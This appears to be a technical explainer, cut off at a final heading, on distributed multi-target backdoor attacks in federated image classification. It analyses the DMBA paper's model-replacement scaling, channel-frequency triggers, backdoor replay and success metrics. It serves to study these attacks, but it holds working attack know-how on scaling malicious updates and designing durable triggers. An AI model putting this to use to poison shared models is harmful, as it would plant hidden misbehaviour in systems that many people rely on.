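# Distributed Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning

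## Federated learning, backdoors and how an attack is measured

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, called clients, such as phones, hospitals or roadside cameras. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and returns only the changed model, and a central server combines these copies into a shared global model. The server never sees the data, so it can do little to check what a client trained on. An adversary who controls a few clients can use them to teach the global model a hidden behaviour, called a backdoor. In a distributed multi-target backdoor attack, each of those clients plants a different backdoor, and the adversary wants all of them to work in the final model. *Act in Collusion* (Liu, Man and colleagues, 2024) set out this problem and proposed a method for it, the Distributed Multi-Target Backdoor Attack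 (DMBA).

### One round of federated averaging

The standard training procedure, federated averaging, comes from a group at Google: McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks a random sample $S_t$ of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Each sampled client $k$ runs ordinary gradient descent on its own data, usually for a few passes, and returns new weights $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average,

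$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k\in S_t}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k},$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds and $n$ is the total over the sample. A client with twice the data counts twice. The new weights go out to the next sample of clients, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging the weights of several neural networks does not always give a usable network. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random weights and got a bad model. When both networks started from the same weights, the average did better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated averaging meets this condition because every client in a round starts from the same weights, $w_t$. We can therefore write the weights that client $k$ returns as $w_t$ plus an update, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and ask how much of that update remains after averaging.

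Many backdoor studies drop the weighting by data size. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *BackFed*, a benchmark suite for federated backdoor attacks and defences, give each of the $m$ sampled clients the same weight:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k\in S_t}\Delta_k.$$

Their reason is that a malicious client could otherwise exaggerate the size of its dataset to gain influence. They also found that published attacks are split between the two versions. The choice affects the attacker budget, which is the number of malicious clients, updates and poisoned samples, together with their weight in the global model.

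### Uneven client data

One person's photographs are not a representative sample of everyone's, and some people take many more than others, so client data are non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) and unbalanced. Researchers who work with a public image dataset have to create this unevenness themselves, and most use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. For each client they draw a set of class proportions, say 60% cats, 30% trucks and the rest spread across other classes, and then assign images to match. The parameter $\alpha$ controls the skew. A very large $\alpha$ gives every client the same mix, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero each client ends up with images of only one class (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019, *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*).

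The skew can lower accuracy even without an attack. Hsu and colleagues divided a standard set of 50,000 training images among 100 clients, 500 to each. In the most skewed settings, plain federated averaging reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 86.0% for ordinary training on the pooled data. Accuracy figures from papers that use different values of $\alpha$ are therefore hard to compare. Dao and colleagues list attack and defence papers that use 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, while Liu and colleagues use 0.8 for DMBA.

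The same $\alpha$ can describe different data splits, because papers define the parameter differently. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by the overall class proportions, so each of ten equally common classes gets a parameter of $\alpha/10$. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives each class the full $\alpha$. With ten such classes and $\alpha = 0.5$, two images drawn at random from one client belong to the same class about 70% of the time on average under the first convention and about 25% under the second. The figure would be 10% if every client had the same class proportions. Comparing two attacks by their $\alpha$ therefore requires knowing which convention each paper uses.

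### What a backdoor is

The usual example of a backdoor involves traffic signs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector for US road signs on data to which they had added stop signs bearing a small sticker, labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector handled ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it classified more than 90% of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. It also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. The sticker is the trigger, the pattern that activates the backdoor. "Speed limit" is the target label, the class the attacker wants the model to output when the trigger is present.

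A backdoor is harder to detect than poisoning that only lowers accuracy. An attacker can corrupt training data so that the model gets a whole class wrong, or send updates that stop training from converging, but testing the model reveals this damage. Gu and colleagues cite an earlier attack on collaborative training in which poisoning 10% of the data made a model misclassify one class 99% of the time, and they note that a routine validation set would have revealed it. A backdoored model passes the same check because the validation images do not carry the trigger.

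In the road-sign experiment, one party ran all of the training, but a federated attacker controls only part of it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) set out the assumptions that most later work has kept. The attacker controls the data, training procedure and returned weights of the clients it has compromised, but not the server's averaging rule or the honest clients. Uneven client data makes malicious updates harder to detect, because honest updates also differ widely and an unusual one does not prove malice. Where the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the combined update, the server cannot inspect individual updates at all.

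### Model replacement

Averaging itself gives some protection. Suppose that ten clients take part in a round with equal weight and that one is malicious. Follow a single weight in the network, now at 0.50, which the attacker wants at 0.70. Suppose also that training has nearly converged, so that the nine honest clients return 0.50 or scatter evenly around it. If the attacker returns 0.70, the average comes to

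$$\frac{0.70 + 9\times 0.50}{10} = 0.52.$$

Averaging leaves one tenth of the malicious update. But the protocol doesn't require the attacker to return the weights it trained. The attacker can multiply its update of 0.20 by ten and return $0.50 + 10\times 0.20 = 2.50$. The average is then $(2.50 + 9\times 0.50)/10 = 0.70$, the value it wanted.

This is model replacement, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced. If $X$ is the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have, the attacker submits

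$$\tilde{w} = w_t + \gamma\,(X - w_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{\eta},$$

where $N$ is the number of clients in the whole system and $\eta$ is a server learning rate that sets how far the global model moves each round. The factor equals the number of sampled clients only when $\eta = N/m$, as in the example. In their own image experiments they had 100 clients, sampled ten per round and set $\eta = 1$, so each update entered with a weight of one hundredth and the scaling factor was 100. The method works best late in training, when the honest updates largely cancel out. Earlier on they add movement of their own, and the server's new model lands somewhere near $X$ instead of on it.

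Scaling the malicious update was much more effective than only training on poisoned data. When one malicious client took part in a single round, the scaled attack raised the backdoor's accuracy to almost 100% immediately, whereas unscaled poisoning failed to install the backdoor. When the attacker could act repeatedly, the scaled attack with 1% of the clients did as well as unscaled poisoning with 20%.

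It is less clear whether model replacement would work for a real attacker. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic because it assumes a stronger attacker. Scaled updates are also conspicuously large. Dao and colleagues ran a scaled one-round attack that succeeded on 99.4% of triggered images under plain averaging and on 0.0% once the server capped the size of each update. DMBA also uses model replacement, with an adjustable scaling factor, so its results reflect scaled updates as well as its trigger design.

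### Measuring success

Two numbers describe a backdoored model at any given moment. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that it assigns to the target label. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, a survey of the field, note that most attacks count as successful only if both are high. With several backdoors each needs its own ASR. If backdoor $i$ has trigger $\phi_i$ and target label $\tau_i$, and $b(x;\phi_i)$ is the test image $x$ with that trigger added, then

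$$\mathrm{ASR}_i = \frac{\text{number of test images } x \text{ with } f(b(x;\phi_i)) = \tau_i}{\text{number of test images}},$$

where $f$ is the global model.

A failed backdoor can still have an ASR above zero. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried unscaled poisoning with a pixel pattern whose target label was "bird", the score stayed at 10% because a tenth of the images were already birds. Only some evaluations exclude images that already belong to the target class. With ten equally common classes, this choice can change a failed backdoor's ASR by about ten percentage points.

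Clean accuracy can also mislead, because it averages over classes and can hide a large drop in one of them. In one of Gu and colleagues' backdoored road-sign detectors, average accuracy fell only from 90.0% to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs, the attacker's target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%.

Neither number measures how long a backdoor lasts. After the attacker stops, honest clients keep training the model and tend to overwrite the backdoor. *Beyond Traditional Threats* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASR-$t$, the attack success rate $t$ rounds after the attack is complete. It studied a split-trigger attack, in which several clients each train on part of a single trigger with a single target label. The DMBA experiments use ASR-30 and count the 30 rounds for each backdoor from the end of that backdoor's own attack. If the attacks end in different rounds, the ASR-30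 figures describe different versions of the global model. To know whether all the backdoors work at the same time, one would want to measure them in the same round.

ASR-30 is also a single reading from a curve that does not always fall smoothly. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the backdoor weakened just after the attack and then partly recovered. Dao and colleagues report a similarly named but different metric, "ASR" with a subscript 30, which averages ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack and so measures strength while the attacker is still active. They measure persistence by "lifespan", the number of rounds after the attack for which ASR stays above 50%.

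Papers on multi-target attacks often report the average success rate over all the backdoors, which can hide the failure of one of them. Suppose an attacker plants three backdoors, with success rates of 99%, 98% and 1%. The average is 66%, the same as if each backdoor had a success rate of 66%. But the third backdoor almost never works, so an attacker who needed all three has failed.

Real results can be just as uneven. In one CIFAR-10 test of DMBA with a component removed, Liu and colleagues recorded ASRs of 7.30%, 99.98% and 3.58%. The average is about 37%, which is not close to any of the three. The lowest individual ASR is more informative when the aim is for every backdoor to survive. Averaging over repeated runs can mislead in the same way, since a backdoor that works in two runs and fails in a third also averages about 66%.

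### The three datasets

The DMBA experiments use three public sets of small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in 10 classes such as birds, cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has more than 50,000 images of road signs in 43 classes.

The three datasets are not equally hard. Without any attack, the models that Liu and colleagues trained reached a clean accuracy of 77% on CIFAR-10, 72% on CIFAR-100 and 99% on GTSRB. These are the baselines for measuring any drop in accuracy under attack. The name GTSRB can refer to different versions of the dataset in different papers. In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu and colleagues used a reduced version with 16 classes and 23,050 training images, while the version in the DMBA experiments had 43 classes and 39,209 training images.

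## How several backdoors differ from one, and why they erase one another

A backdoor with one target label adds one rule to the global model: if the trigger is present, output that label. Three backdoors with three target labels add three rules, and the model has to tell the triggers apart as well as detect them. Researchers have used "distributed" both for attacks that spread one rule over several clients and for attacks that give each client its own rule, but a good result for one kind is weak evidence about the other.

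### Attacks with one target label

In the original federated attack, Bagdasaryan and colleagues considered a single backdoor, planted by one malicious client or several colluding ones. Colluding clients all train on the same trigger and target label, so their updates push the model in the same direction.

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) kept the single target label but split the trigger. Its "distributed backdoor attack" is the standard split-trigger attack. The full trigger is four small rectangles on an image. Each of four malicious clients adds only its own rectangle to some of its training images and gives those images the target label. At test time the attacker adds all four rectangles at once, a combination that no client trained on.

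The clients need not act in the same round. Xie and colleagues define a "poison interval", the number of rounds between one piece and the next. In their MNIST experiment (handwritten digits), the four clients sent scaled updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18. In a comparison attack, another attacker planted the whole trigger in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split attack still succeeded 89% of the time and the whole-trigger attack 21%. The number of altered pixels matched to within 4%, but the split attack used four scaled updates and the whole-trigger attack used one, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of splitting.

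They also found that the full trigger worked more often than any single piece, and that it could work well even when some pieces worked badly. The attacker therefore loses little if a piece fails when used alone. In an attack with three target labels, however, each failure means that the attacker misses one of the intended goals.

In *Beyond Traditional Threats*, Liu and colleagues extended the design into the Full Combination Backdoor Attack (FCBA). Its clients train on every partial combination of the pieces. A trigger with $p$ pieces has $2^p$ combinations, but one of them is empty (a clean image) and one is the full trigger, which the attacker saves for testing. This leaves

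$$2^p-2$$

combinations, and each goes to a different malicious client. With four pieces there are four single pieces, six pairs and four triples, so the attack uses 14 malicious clients. On a reduced version of GTSRB, FCBA's success rate 120 rounds after the attack was 57.8%, compared with 0.95% for DBA. The two attacks altered similar numbers of pixels, but dividing the same four-piece trigger in the DBA way takes only four clients.

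All 14 clients in FCBA share one target label, so the attack still works if the network confuses two of their patterns. Split-trigger attacks therefore can't show whether a model can hold separate backdoors, however many clients they use.

### Attacks with several target labels

Backdoor attacks with several target labels existed before anyone tried them in federated learning. *Act in Collusion* cites two families. In One-to-N, a single pattern triggers different target labels at different intensities, so a faint mark might produce the label "cat" and a strong one "truck". M-to-N takes its triggers from the content of clean images. Both assume centralised training, in which one party has access to all the data and can mix every backdoor into the same training batches. If learning one backdoor damages another, the loss on the damaged one rises and later training steps can repair it.

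DMBA has no such common training set, because each malicious client trains on its own data. The 2024 version of *Act in Collusion* describes several colluding attackers who each control one client, while the 2026 version describes a single adversary who controls all the malicious clients. The second account fits the method better, because each client in DMBA must make samples of the other clients' backdoors and therefore needs their triggers and labels. Separate attackers would have to share this information, which a single adversary already has. But a single adversary could also train all three backdoors on every client it controls, so the choice to give each client a different one needs its own justification.

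Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, studied rival attackers who do not know one another's data, models or target labels, or even that the others exist. Such an attacker may not mind if the other backdoors fail. The default setup had three attackers among 100 clients, and the server sampled ten clients per round. Each attacker had to wait for the server to pick it during a window of 100 rounds.

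| Attack | Who controls what | Triggers and target labels | What the global model must learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-target | One adversary controls one client, or several that train on the same backdoor | One trigger, one label | One rule |
| Split-trigger: DBA | Cooperating clients, each with one piece of the trigger | One trigger in pieces, one label | One rule for the assembled trigger |
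| Split-trigger: FCBA | Cooperating clients, each with one partial combination of pieces | One trigger in overlapping parts, one label | One rule for the assembled trigger |
| Centralised multi-target: One-to-N, M-to-N | One party controls the whole training process | Several triggers, or one at several intensities; several labels | Several rules, learned together |
| Coordinated clients with different targets: DMBA | One adversary or a colluding group; each client has its own backdoor and knows the others | Several triggers, several labels | Several rules, learned mostly apart; all must work |
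| Rival attackers with different targets | Separate adversaries who share no information | Several triggers, several labels | Several rules, learned apart; each attacker needs only its own |

The quickest way to tell which attack a paper's experiments used is to count the target labels. The next thing to check is whether the malicious clients share information, because a defence that stops three independent attackers may not stop three clients controlled by one adversary. The lowest success rate among the backdoors is a useful score only when the clients are coordinated, so for rival attackers it makes more sense to measure each one's own success rate.

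### The local and global objectives

Liu and colleagues write DMBA's aim as two minimisation problems, one for each malicious client and one for the global model. In slightly tidied notation, with $b(x;\phi_i)$ again standing for image $x$ with trigger $\phi_i$ added, client $i$ looks for the weights

$$\theta_i^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_i}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in D_i^{\mathrm{cln}}}\ell\big[f(x;\theta_i),\,y\big]+\sum_{x\in D_i^{\mathrm{poi}}}\ell\big[f(b(x;\phi_i);\theta_i),\,\tau_i\big]\right).$$

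Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the intended label. The first sum covers the client's clean images and their true labels $y$, and the second covers its poisoned images and its own target label. The client therefore trains the model to classify clean images correctly and to learn this one backdoor.

The global objective includes the backdoors of all $M$ malicious clients:

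$$\theta_G^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta_G}\left(\sum_{(x,y)\in D^{\mathrm{cln}}}\ell\big[f(x;\theta_G),\,y\big]+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{x\in D_i^{\mathrm{poi}}}\ell\big[f(b(x;\phi_i);\theta_G),\,\tau_i\big]\right).$$

Neither the server nor the clients solve this second, global problem. The server averages weights and has no triggered images to compute the loss on. Each client solves only its local problem, whose loss has no term for the other clients' backdoors. If training on backdoor 2 destroys backdoor 1, client 2's loss doesn't rise, so its training doesn't correct the damage. Backdoor replay, in which each malicious client trains on a few samples of the other backdoors, brings the local problem closer to the global one.

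Liu and colleagues want the backdoors to last through many rounds of honest training, but neither formula includes this goal. They check it afterwards with ASR-30.

Under the global objective, two backdoors with the same trigger but different target labels can't both work reliably. The model gives each image only one label, so their success rates can't add up to more than 100%, whatever the weights. Similar triggers come close to this limit if the network treats them as the same pattern. In one CIFAR-10 test of three backdoors with heavily overlapping triggers, Liu and colleagues recorded success rates of 95.40%, 0% and 0%. Letting the target labels overlap instead did little harm, with an average success rate of 95.62%.

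### The preliminary test on road signs

To motivate DMBA, Liu and colleagues first ran a simpler attack on GTSRB, a road-sign dataset. Three malicious clients injected three backdoors, with different triggers and target labels, in different rounds. Each new backdoor weakened an earlier one.

In the 2026 version, the triggers are white blocks at three positions in the image; the 2024 version describes them differently. The white blocks differ only in position, so a network might well treat them as variants of one trigger. More distinct patterns might have interfered less with one another.

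Liu and colleagues then compared the gradients that the three clients had uploaded. They measured cosine similarity, which for two vectors $u$ and $v$ is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The values for the three pairs of clients were all negative (−0.1124, −0.1677 and −0.0438), which Liu and colleagues took as evidence that the malicious updates conflict. They argue that similar triggers compete for the same model parameters, and that each new backdoor produces gradients that cancel earlier malicious updates.

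### How much opposition the cosines show

A negative cosine means that one update partly undoes another, but these values are close to zero. To see how much an update at such an angle would undo, take a model with only two weights. Suppose that backdoor 1 gets stronger as the model moves to the right, and that client 1 contributes the update $(1,0)$. Client 2 contributes $(-0.17,\,0.99)$, which has almost the same length and a cosine of −0.17 with client 1's update, about the most negative value in the test. Their sum is

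$$(1,0)+(-0.17,\,0.99)=(0.83,\,0.99).$$

Backdoor 1 keeps 83% of its movement to the right. At a cosine of −0.0438, it would keep about 96%. The updates would have to be much more opposed to cancel most of that movement. If client 2 sent $(-0.90,\,0.44)$, the sum would be $(0.10,\,0.44)$, and backdoor 1 would keep only 10%.

So if the updates had similar lengths, angles like these would explain a modest loss but not the near-total failure of a backdoor. The three cosines alone can't show whether the angles caused the failure, because cosine similarity ignores length. For example, an update of $(-1,\,5.9)$ also has a cosine of −0.17 with $(1,0)$, but adding the two gives $(0,\,5.9)$, which removes all of backdoor 1's progress. Client 2's update would have to be about six times as long as client 1's to have this effect. A small loss of movement can also cause a large loss of success if the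 backdoor was only just strong enough to change the model's answer.

They also cover only the softmax layer, the network's last layer, which turns internal features into a score for each class. Trigger detection happens mostly in the earlier layers, where the conflict could be stronger or absent.

The last layer is in any case a place where one would expect some opposition, because raising the probability of one class lowers that of the others. A simplified calculation gives an idea of the size. For a triggered image with feature vector $h$ and target label $\tau$, the gradient of the loss in this layer (ignoring bias terms) is

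$$(p-e_\tau)\,h^{\top},$$

where $p$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $e_\tau$ has a 1 in position $\tau$ and zeros elsewhere. Suppose that two triggers produce exactly the same features and that the model's predictions are spread evenly over all $C$ classes. The cosine between the two gradients is then $-1/(C-1)$, or −0.024 for the 43 classes of GTSRB. The different target labels are enough to produce this slight opposition.

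Suppose client 2 starts from a model that already contains backdoor 1 and does not distinguish the two triggers, so it assigns client 1's target label to client 2's triggered images. Client 2 has to undo that association before it can install its own. If we compare its gradient with client 1's original gradient, the same calculation gives about −0.72. The measured values are much closer to −0.024 than to −0.72. However, real uploads combine many training steps and include clean images, which can hide a strong conflict on the triggered ones, so the calculation is only a rough guide to scale.

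The clients also injected their backdoors in different rounds, so they started from different global models. The cosine between their gradients therefore can't show whether the two backdoors would have conflicted if both clients had started from the same model.

Liu and colleagues partly addressed this in another experiment. They took one converged clean model, trained it separately on 14 poisoned samples for each backdoor, and compared the resulting gradients. DMBA's channel-frequency triggers, which alter selected frequencies in different colour channels, gave positive cosines that were higher than those for three other trigger designs. This is better evidence that the choice of trigger affects how well the gradients agree.

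Gradient agreement did not reliably predict which attack would do best. Another design, which used triangles in different corners of the image, had less gradient agreement than DMBA. Yet its three backdoors averaged 99.51% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.76% for DMBA. On CIFAR-10, DMBA was about one point ahead. The CIFAR-100 result would be hard to explain if gradient conflict were the main factor in whether backdoors survive. Trigger strength probably matters too, since the triangles are much easier to see and may be easier for a network to learn.

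### Opposed updates in one round

"Gradient conflict" can refer to several different processes. In the simplest, two malicious clients take part in the same round with updates that point in opposite directions, and the updates partly cancel when the server averages them. This would happen even if both clients had trained perfectly.

Conflict between malicious updates during aggregation can't explain the result of the preliminary GTSRB test, because the malicious clients injected in different rounds and each malicious update was averaged only with honest ones. In the 2026 version, Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe backdoor replay as a way of reducing such conflict. That description would fit an attack in which all the clients act together, but when clients take turns, the damage has to occur across rounds.

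### Later training that overwrites an earlier backdoor

When the clients take turns, client 2 begins with a model that already contains backdoor 1. Suppose this model has learned to label any sign with a white block as class 0. Client 2 trains on signs with a white block in a different position and labels them class 20. If the model hasn't learned to tell the positions apart, the quickest way to fit the new labels is to weaken the link between white blocks and class 0, and backdoor 1 fails because it depended on that link.

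Model replacement makes this worse. In the two-weight example, let the global model stand at $(1,0)$ after client 1's attack, and suppose that client 2's local training takes it to $(0.1,\,1)$, which means that it has forgotten most of backdoor 1. Without scaling, and with nine honest clients that stay at $(1,0)$, the new average is

$$\frac{9\,(1,0)+(0.1,\,1)}{10}=(0.91,\,0.10).$$

Backdoor 1 survives, but backdoor 2 is barely present. With full scaling, the global model moves to $(0.1,\,1)$. Scaling carries both client 2's backdoor and whatever client 2's model forgot during local training into the global model, which gives the last attacker to act a large advantage.

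The results without backdoor replay fit this account. Liu and colleagues removed replay from DMBA while keeping the number of poisoned samples per batch the same. On each of the three datasets, one backdoor scored almost 100% and the other two between 0% and 7.30%. They identify the high-scoring backdoor as the one injected most recently.

However, client 2's backdoor was the survivor on all three datasets, even though Liu and colleagues randomised the order of injection. Client 2 may have come last each time, perhaps because they drew the order once and kept it, or its trigger may have been the strongest. In another CIFAR-100 test with a smaller trigger, client 2's backdoor again succeeded 99.1% of the time while the others stayed below 4%. Repeating the experiment with each client going last would show whether the order or the trigger determines which backdoor survives.

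A comparison with DBA suggests that attackers can take turns without weakening the backdoor when they share a target label. Xie and colleagues also planted the pieces of their trigger in separate rounds with scaled updates, and the full trigger worked well afterwards. Later pieces could build on earlier ones because all of them were tied to the same label.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, found the same contrast within a single study. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different information about the same people or objects, and all contribute to every prediction. Two attackers with the same target label did better than one attacker alone, while two with different target labels weakened each other. The setting is quite different from DMBA's, and the test used a dataset with only two classes, which puts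 the two attackers in direct competition. The result still supports the idea that conflicting labels are a large part of the problem.

Training by honest clients can also overwrite backdoors, but it seems too slow to explain these sudden failures. Liu and colleagues varied the interval between attacks on GTSRB from 2 to 10 rounds, and the average success rate stayed between 99.29% and 99.91%. They take this as evidence for a moderate interval, arguing that short gaps increase interference and long gaps allow forgetting. The differences are too small to support that, and the longest fixed interval gave the highest average. Replay was active throughout, which may have hidden any effect of timing.

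"Erase" may also be too strong for some of these failures. In the CIFAR-10 test without replay, client 3's backdoor scored 3.58% when the attack stopped and 38.88% thirty rounds later. Honest clients have no triggered images, so they could not have retaught the model this backdoor. Some trace of it must have remained in the weights while another backdoor suppressed it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw a single backdoor dip and partly recover after a scaled attack, so disturbance from scaling could also partly explain the drop and recovery here.

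### Triggers that the network cannot tell apart

Li and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from the network's internal features. They divide the model into a feature extractor $h$ and a classifier $c$, so that its output for an image is $c(h(x))$. If two triggers lead to nearly the same features,

$$h(b(x;\phi_1))\approx h(b(x;\phi_2)),$$

then the classifier has almost nothing with which to separate them. It will usually give both images the same label, and whichever attacker currently dominates the model determines what that label is. Li and colleagues argue that ordinary backdoor training makes such overlap likely. It tends to place triggered images far from every class of clean images, and attackers who use similar methods end up in the same region and compete for the same neurons.

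If a network treated three triggers as a single trigger, it would give every triggered image the same label, so one attacker would score 100%, the others 0%, and the average would be 33%. The measurements are close to this pattern. With three attackers using plain poisoning on CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 31.88%, the gap between the best and worst backdoors was 87.68 points, and at least one attacker exceeded 90%, so one backdoor must have worked about 90% of the time and the other two about 3%. For plain poisoning and one other older method, the averages were between 31% and 34% on all three datasets when the server used no defence.

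Simple overwriting would give the same average, though, because it also leaves one working backdoor out of three. To tell the two processes apart, one could add a losing trigger to test images and record which label the model returns, since a success rate counts every label except the trigger's own target as a failure. If the model returns the winning backdoor's target label, it is confusing the triggers. If it returns the true class, the losing backdoor is gone or dormant.

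Li and colleagues also plotted the features with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Under the older attacks, images with different attackers' triggers appeared close together. Such plots can distort distances, so they support the explanation without proving it. The success of A3FL, an existing method that adjusts its triggers during training, is more persuasive. In the same test with three rival attackers, it averaged about 99% on all three datasets without a defence. Li and colleagues' own method, Mirage, which makes triggered images resemble clean images of the target class, did equally well. Neither method requires the attackers to cooperate, so attackers with different targets don't have to interfere with one another. Interference depends heavily on the triggers and how the attackers train them.

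This explanation is compatible with overwriting. When the features are similar, client 2's training tends to undo what the model learned from client 1, and the order of the attacks then affects which backdoor wins. *Act in Collusion* combines the two ideas in much this way, using distinct triggers to address the similar features and replay to address the overwriting, though Liu and colleagues describe both in terms of gradients.

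### Limited model capacity

Lack of capacity is an unlikely reason for three backdoors to erase one another, although a network has a finite number of weights and can't keep storing new rules without eventually losing others. When Liu and colleagues restored replay on GTSRB, the same small network that had held one backdoor held all three, with success rates of 98.72%, 99.83% and 99.30%. Its clean accuracy also rose, from 94.70% to 98.13%. The network therefore had enough capacity for all three, and the problem was in the earlier training. In the rival setting, Li and colleagues put five backdoors into ResNet-18, a common image network, with an average success rate of 98.5% on CIFAR-10.

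The model's capacity may matter when there are many backdoors. DMBA's average success rate stayed near or above 90% with up to nine malicious clients, fell to around 80% with 12 and 15, and collapsed with 18, when the model also lost nearly all its ability to classify clean images. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline partly to finite capacity. But each added backdoor also added a malicious client, so scaled updates from 18 clients might have wrecked the model even if it had ample room for 18 backdoors. Training the same network centrally on all 18 would test this, since it removes both the scaling and the separate clients. If the network learned them all, capacity could not be the reason for the collapse.

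Several backdoors can fail to coexist even when one party controls all the triggers. Zhao and colleagues tested a vertical attack in which a single malicious party planted backdoors for several target labels. The attack succeeded every time for the most common class and never for the others, although there was no rival attacker and no need to combine separate malicious updates. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when targets compete, training favours the label that is easiest to learn, which is usually the most common class.

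## What happened to attack success and clean accuracy on the three datasets

Liu and colleagues compared DMBA's channel-frequency triggers with three other kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB. All three DMBA backdoors worked on every dataset, but so did backdoors that used plain triangles, which lasted longer in most measurements. On CIFAR-100, the attacked model lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy.

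### The experiment

Each test had three malicious clients with one backdoor each. On CIFAR-10, for example, the target labels were aeroplane, deer and frog. The malicious clients waited until the global model had converged, then took turns injecting their backdoors with scaled updates, three rounds per backdoor. Liu and colleagues ran every test three times and reported the averages. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100, a lighter ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and a small six-layer network for GTSRB.

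It is unclear how much weight the attackers had in any one round. In *SoK*, a systematic review of distributed backdoor attacks, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) list three attackers for DMBA but found no figure for how many took part per round.

A computer can convert each colour channel of an image into a grid of frequencies, which records the strength of each wave pattern in the channel, from coarse (low frequencies) to fine (high frequencies). DMBA's triggers change a small block of high frequencies in this grid, in the red channel for one backdoor, the green for another and the blue for the third. DTB (transparency blocks) puts white squares in the four corners of the image, and its three backdoors differ only in the squares' opacity. DCM (channel masks) adds a different pattern of pixel changes to each colour channel. DLT (triangles at different positions) puts a triangle in a different corner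 for each backdoor. The 2024 version of the paper calls the last three methods BadNets-t, DMM and TargetNet-l.

| Dataset | Trigger | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR of backdoors 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Average ASR | ASR-30 of backdoors 1 / 2 / 3 (%) | Average ASR-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (77% without an attack) | DMBA | 72.97 | 96.73 / 93.97 / 97.06 | 95.92 | 73.12 / 88.84 / 95.99 | 85.98 |
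| | DTB | 71.86 | 81.57 / 84.17 / 91.06 | 85.60 | 28.08 / 74.73 / 92.43 | 65.08 |
| | DCM | 71.02 | 88.63 / 97.10 / 95.69 | 93.81 | 60.98 / 90.53 / 83.92 | 78.48 |
| | DLT | 73.16 | 96.32 / 95.37 / 92.83 | 94.84 | 87.09 / 91.51 / 87.39 | 88.66 |
| CIFAR-100 (72% without an attack) | DMBA | 53.74 | 86.68 / 96.19 / 80.42 | 87.76 | 71.40 / 84.45 / 67.76 | 74.54 |
| | DTB | 55.83 | 93.26 / 94.57 / 99.29 | 95.71 | 59.39 / 82.47 / 98.40 | 80.09 |
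| | DCM | 52.47† | 80.88† / 91.08† / 23.65† | 65.20† | 65.72† / 75.82† / 19.77† | 53.77† |
| | DLT | 56.32 | 99.83 / 99.67 / 99.04 | 99.51 | 99.36 / 93.24 / 98.97 | 97.19 |
| GTSRB (99% without an attack) | DMBA | 97.72 | 94.51 / 91.76 / 95.09 | 93.79 | 93.14 / 99.67 / 78.07 | 90.29 |
| | DTB | 98.11 | 3.37† / 100 / 91.73 | 65.03† | 89.92 / 99.97 / 51.18 | 80.36 |
| | DCM | 99.47 | 65.72† / 96.63 / 92.30 | 84.88† | 86.47 / 88.71 / 88.05 | 87.74 |
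| | DLT | 98.33 | 99.36† / 95.41 / 89.31 | 94.69† | 84.63 / 92.78 / 86.59 | 88.00 |

A dagger marks a figure that may be wrong because it repeats a result from another experiment or is hard to reconcile with a later measurement.

### Whether the rival triggers used replay

Liu and colleagues describe the three rivals as trigger designs and do not say whether the malicious clients also used backdoor replay with them. The results suggest they did. When Liu and colleagues switched replay off for DMBA, only one of the three backdoors worked on each dataset, but with the triangles, all three scored above 89% on every dataset.

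In the 2024 version's preliminary test on GTSRB, the three clients used the same trigger at different transparencies, without replay, and each new backdoor disabled the earlier ones. DTB is almost the same attack on the same dataset, yet at least two of its backdoors had attack success rates above 90%. Replay is the most likely reason, but this is an inference, and the two tests may have differed in other ways.

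If it is correct, the main comparison tests only the choice of trigger. The triangle attack would then be DMBA with a different trigger, and its good results would be evidence for replay and against the idea that several backdoors need channel-frequency triggers to survive.

### Repeated and inconsistent figures

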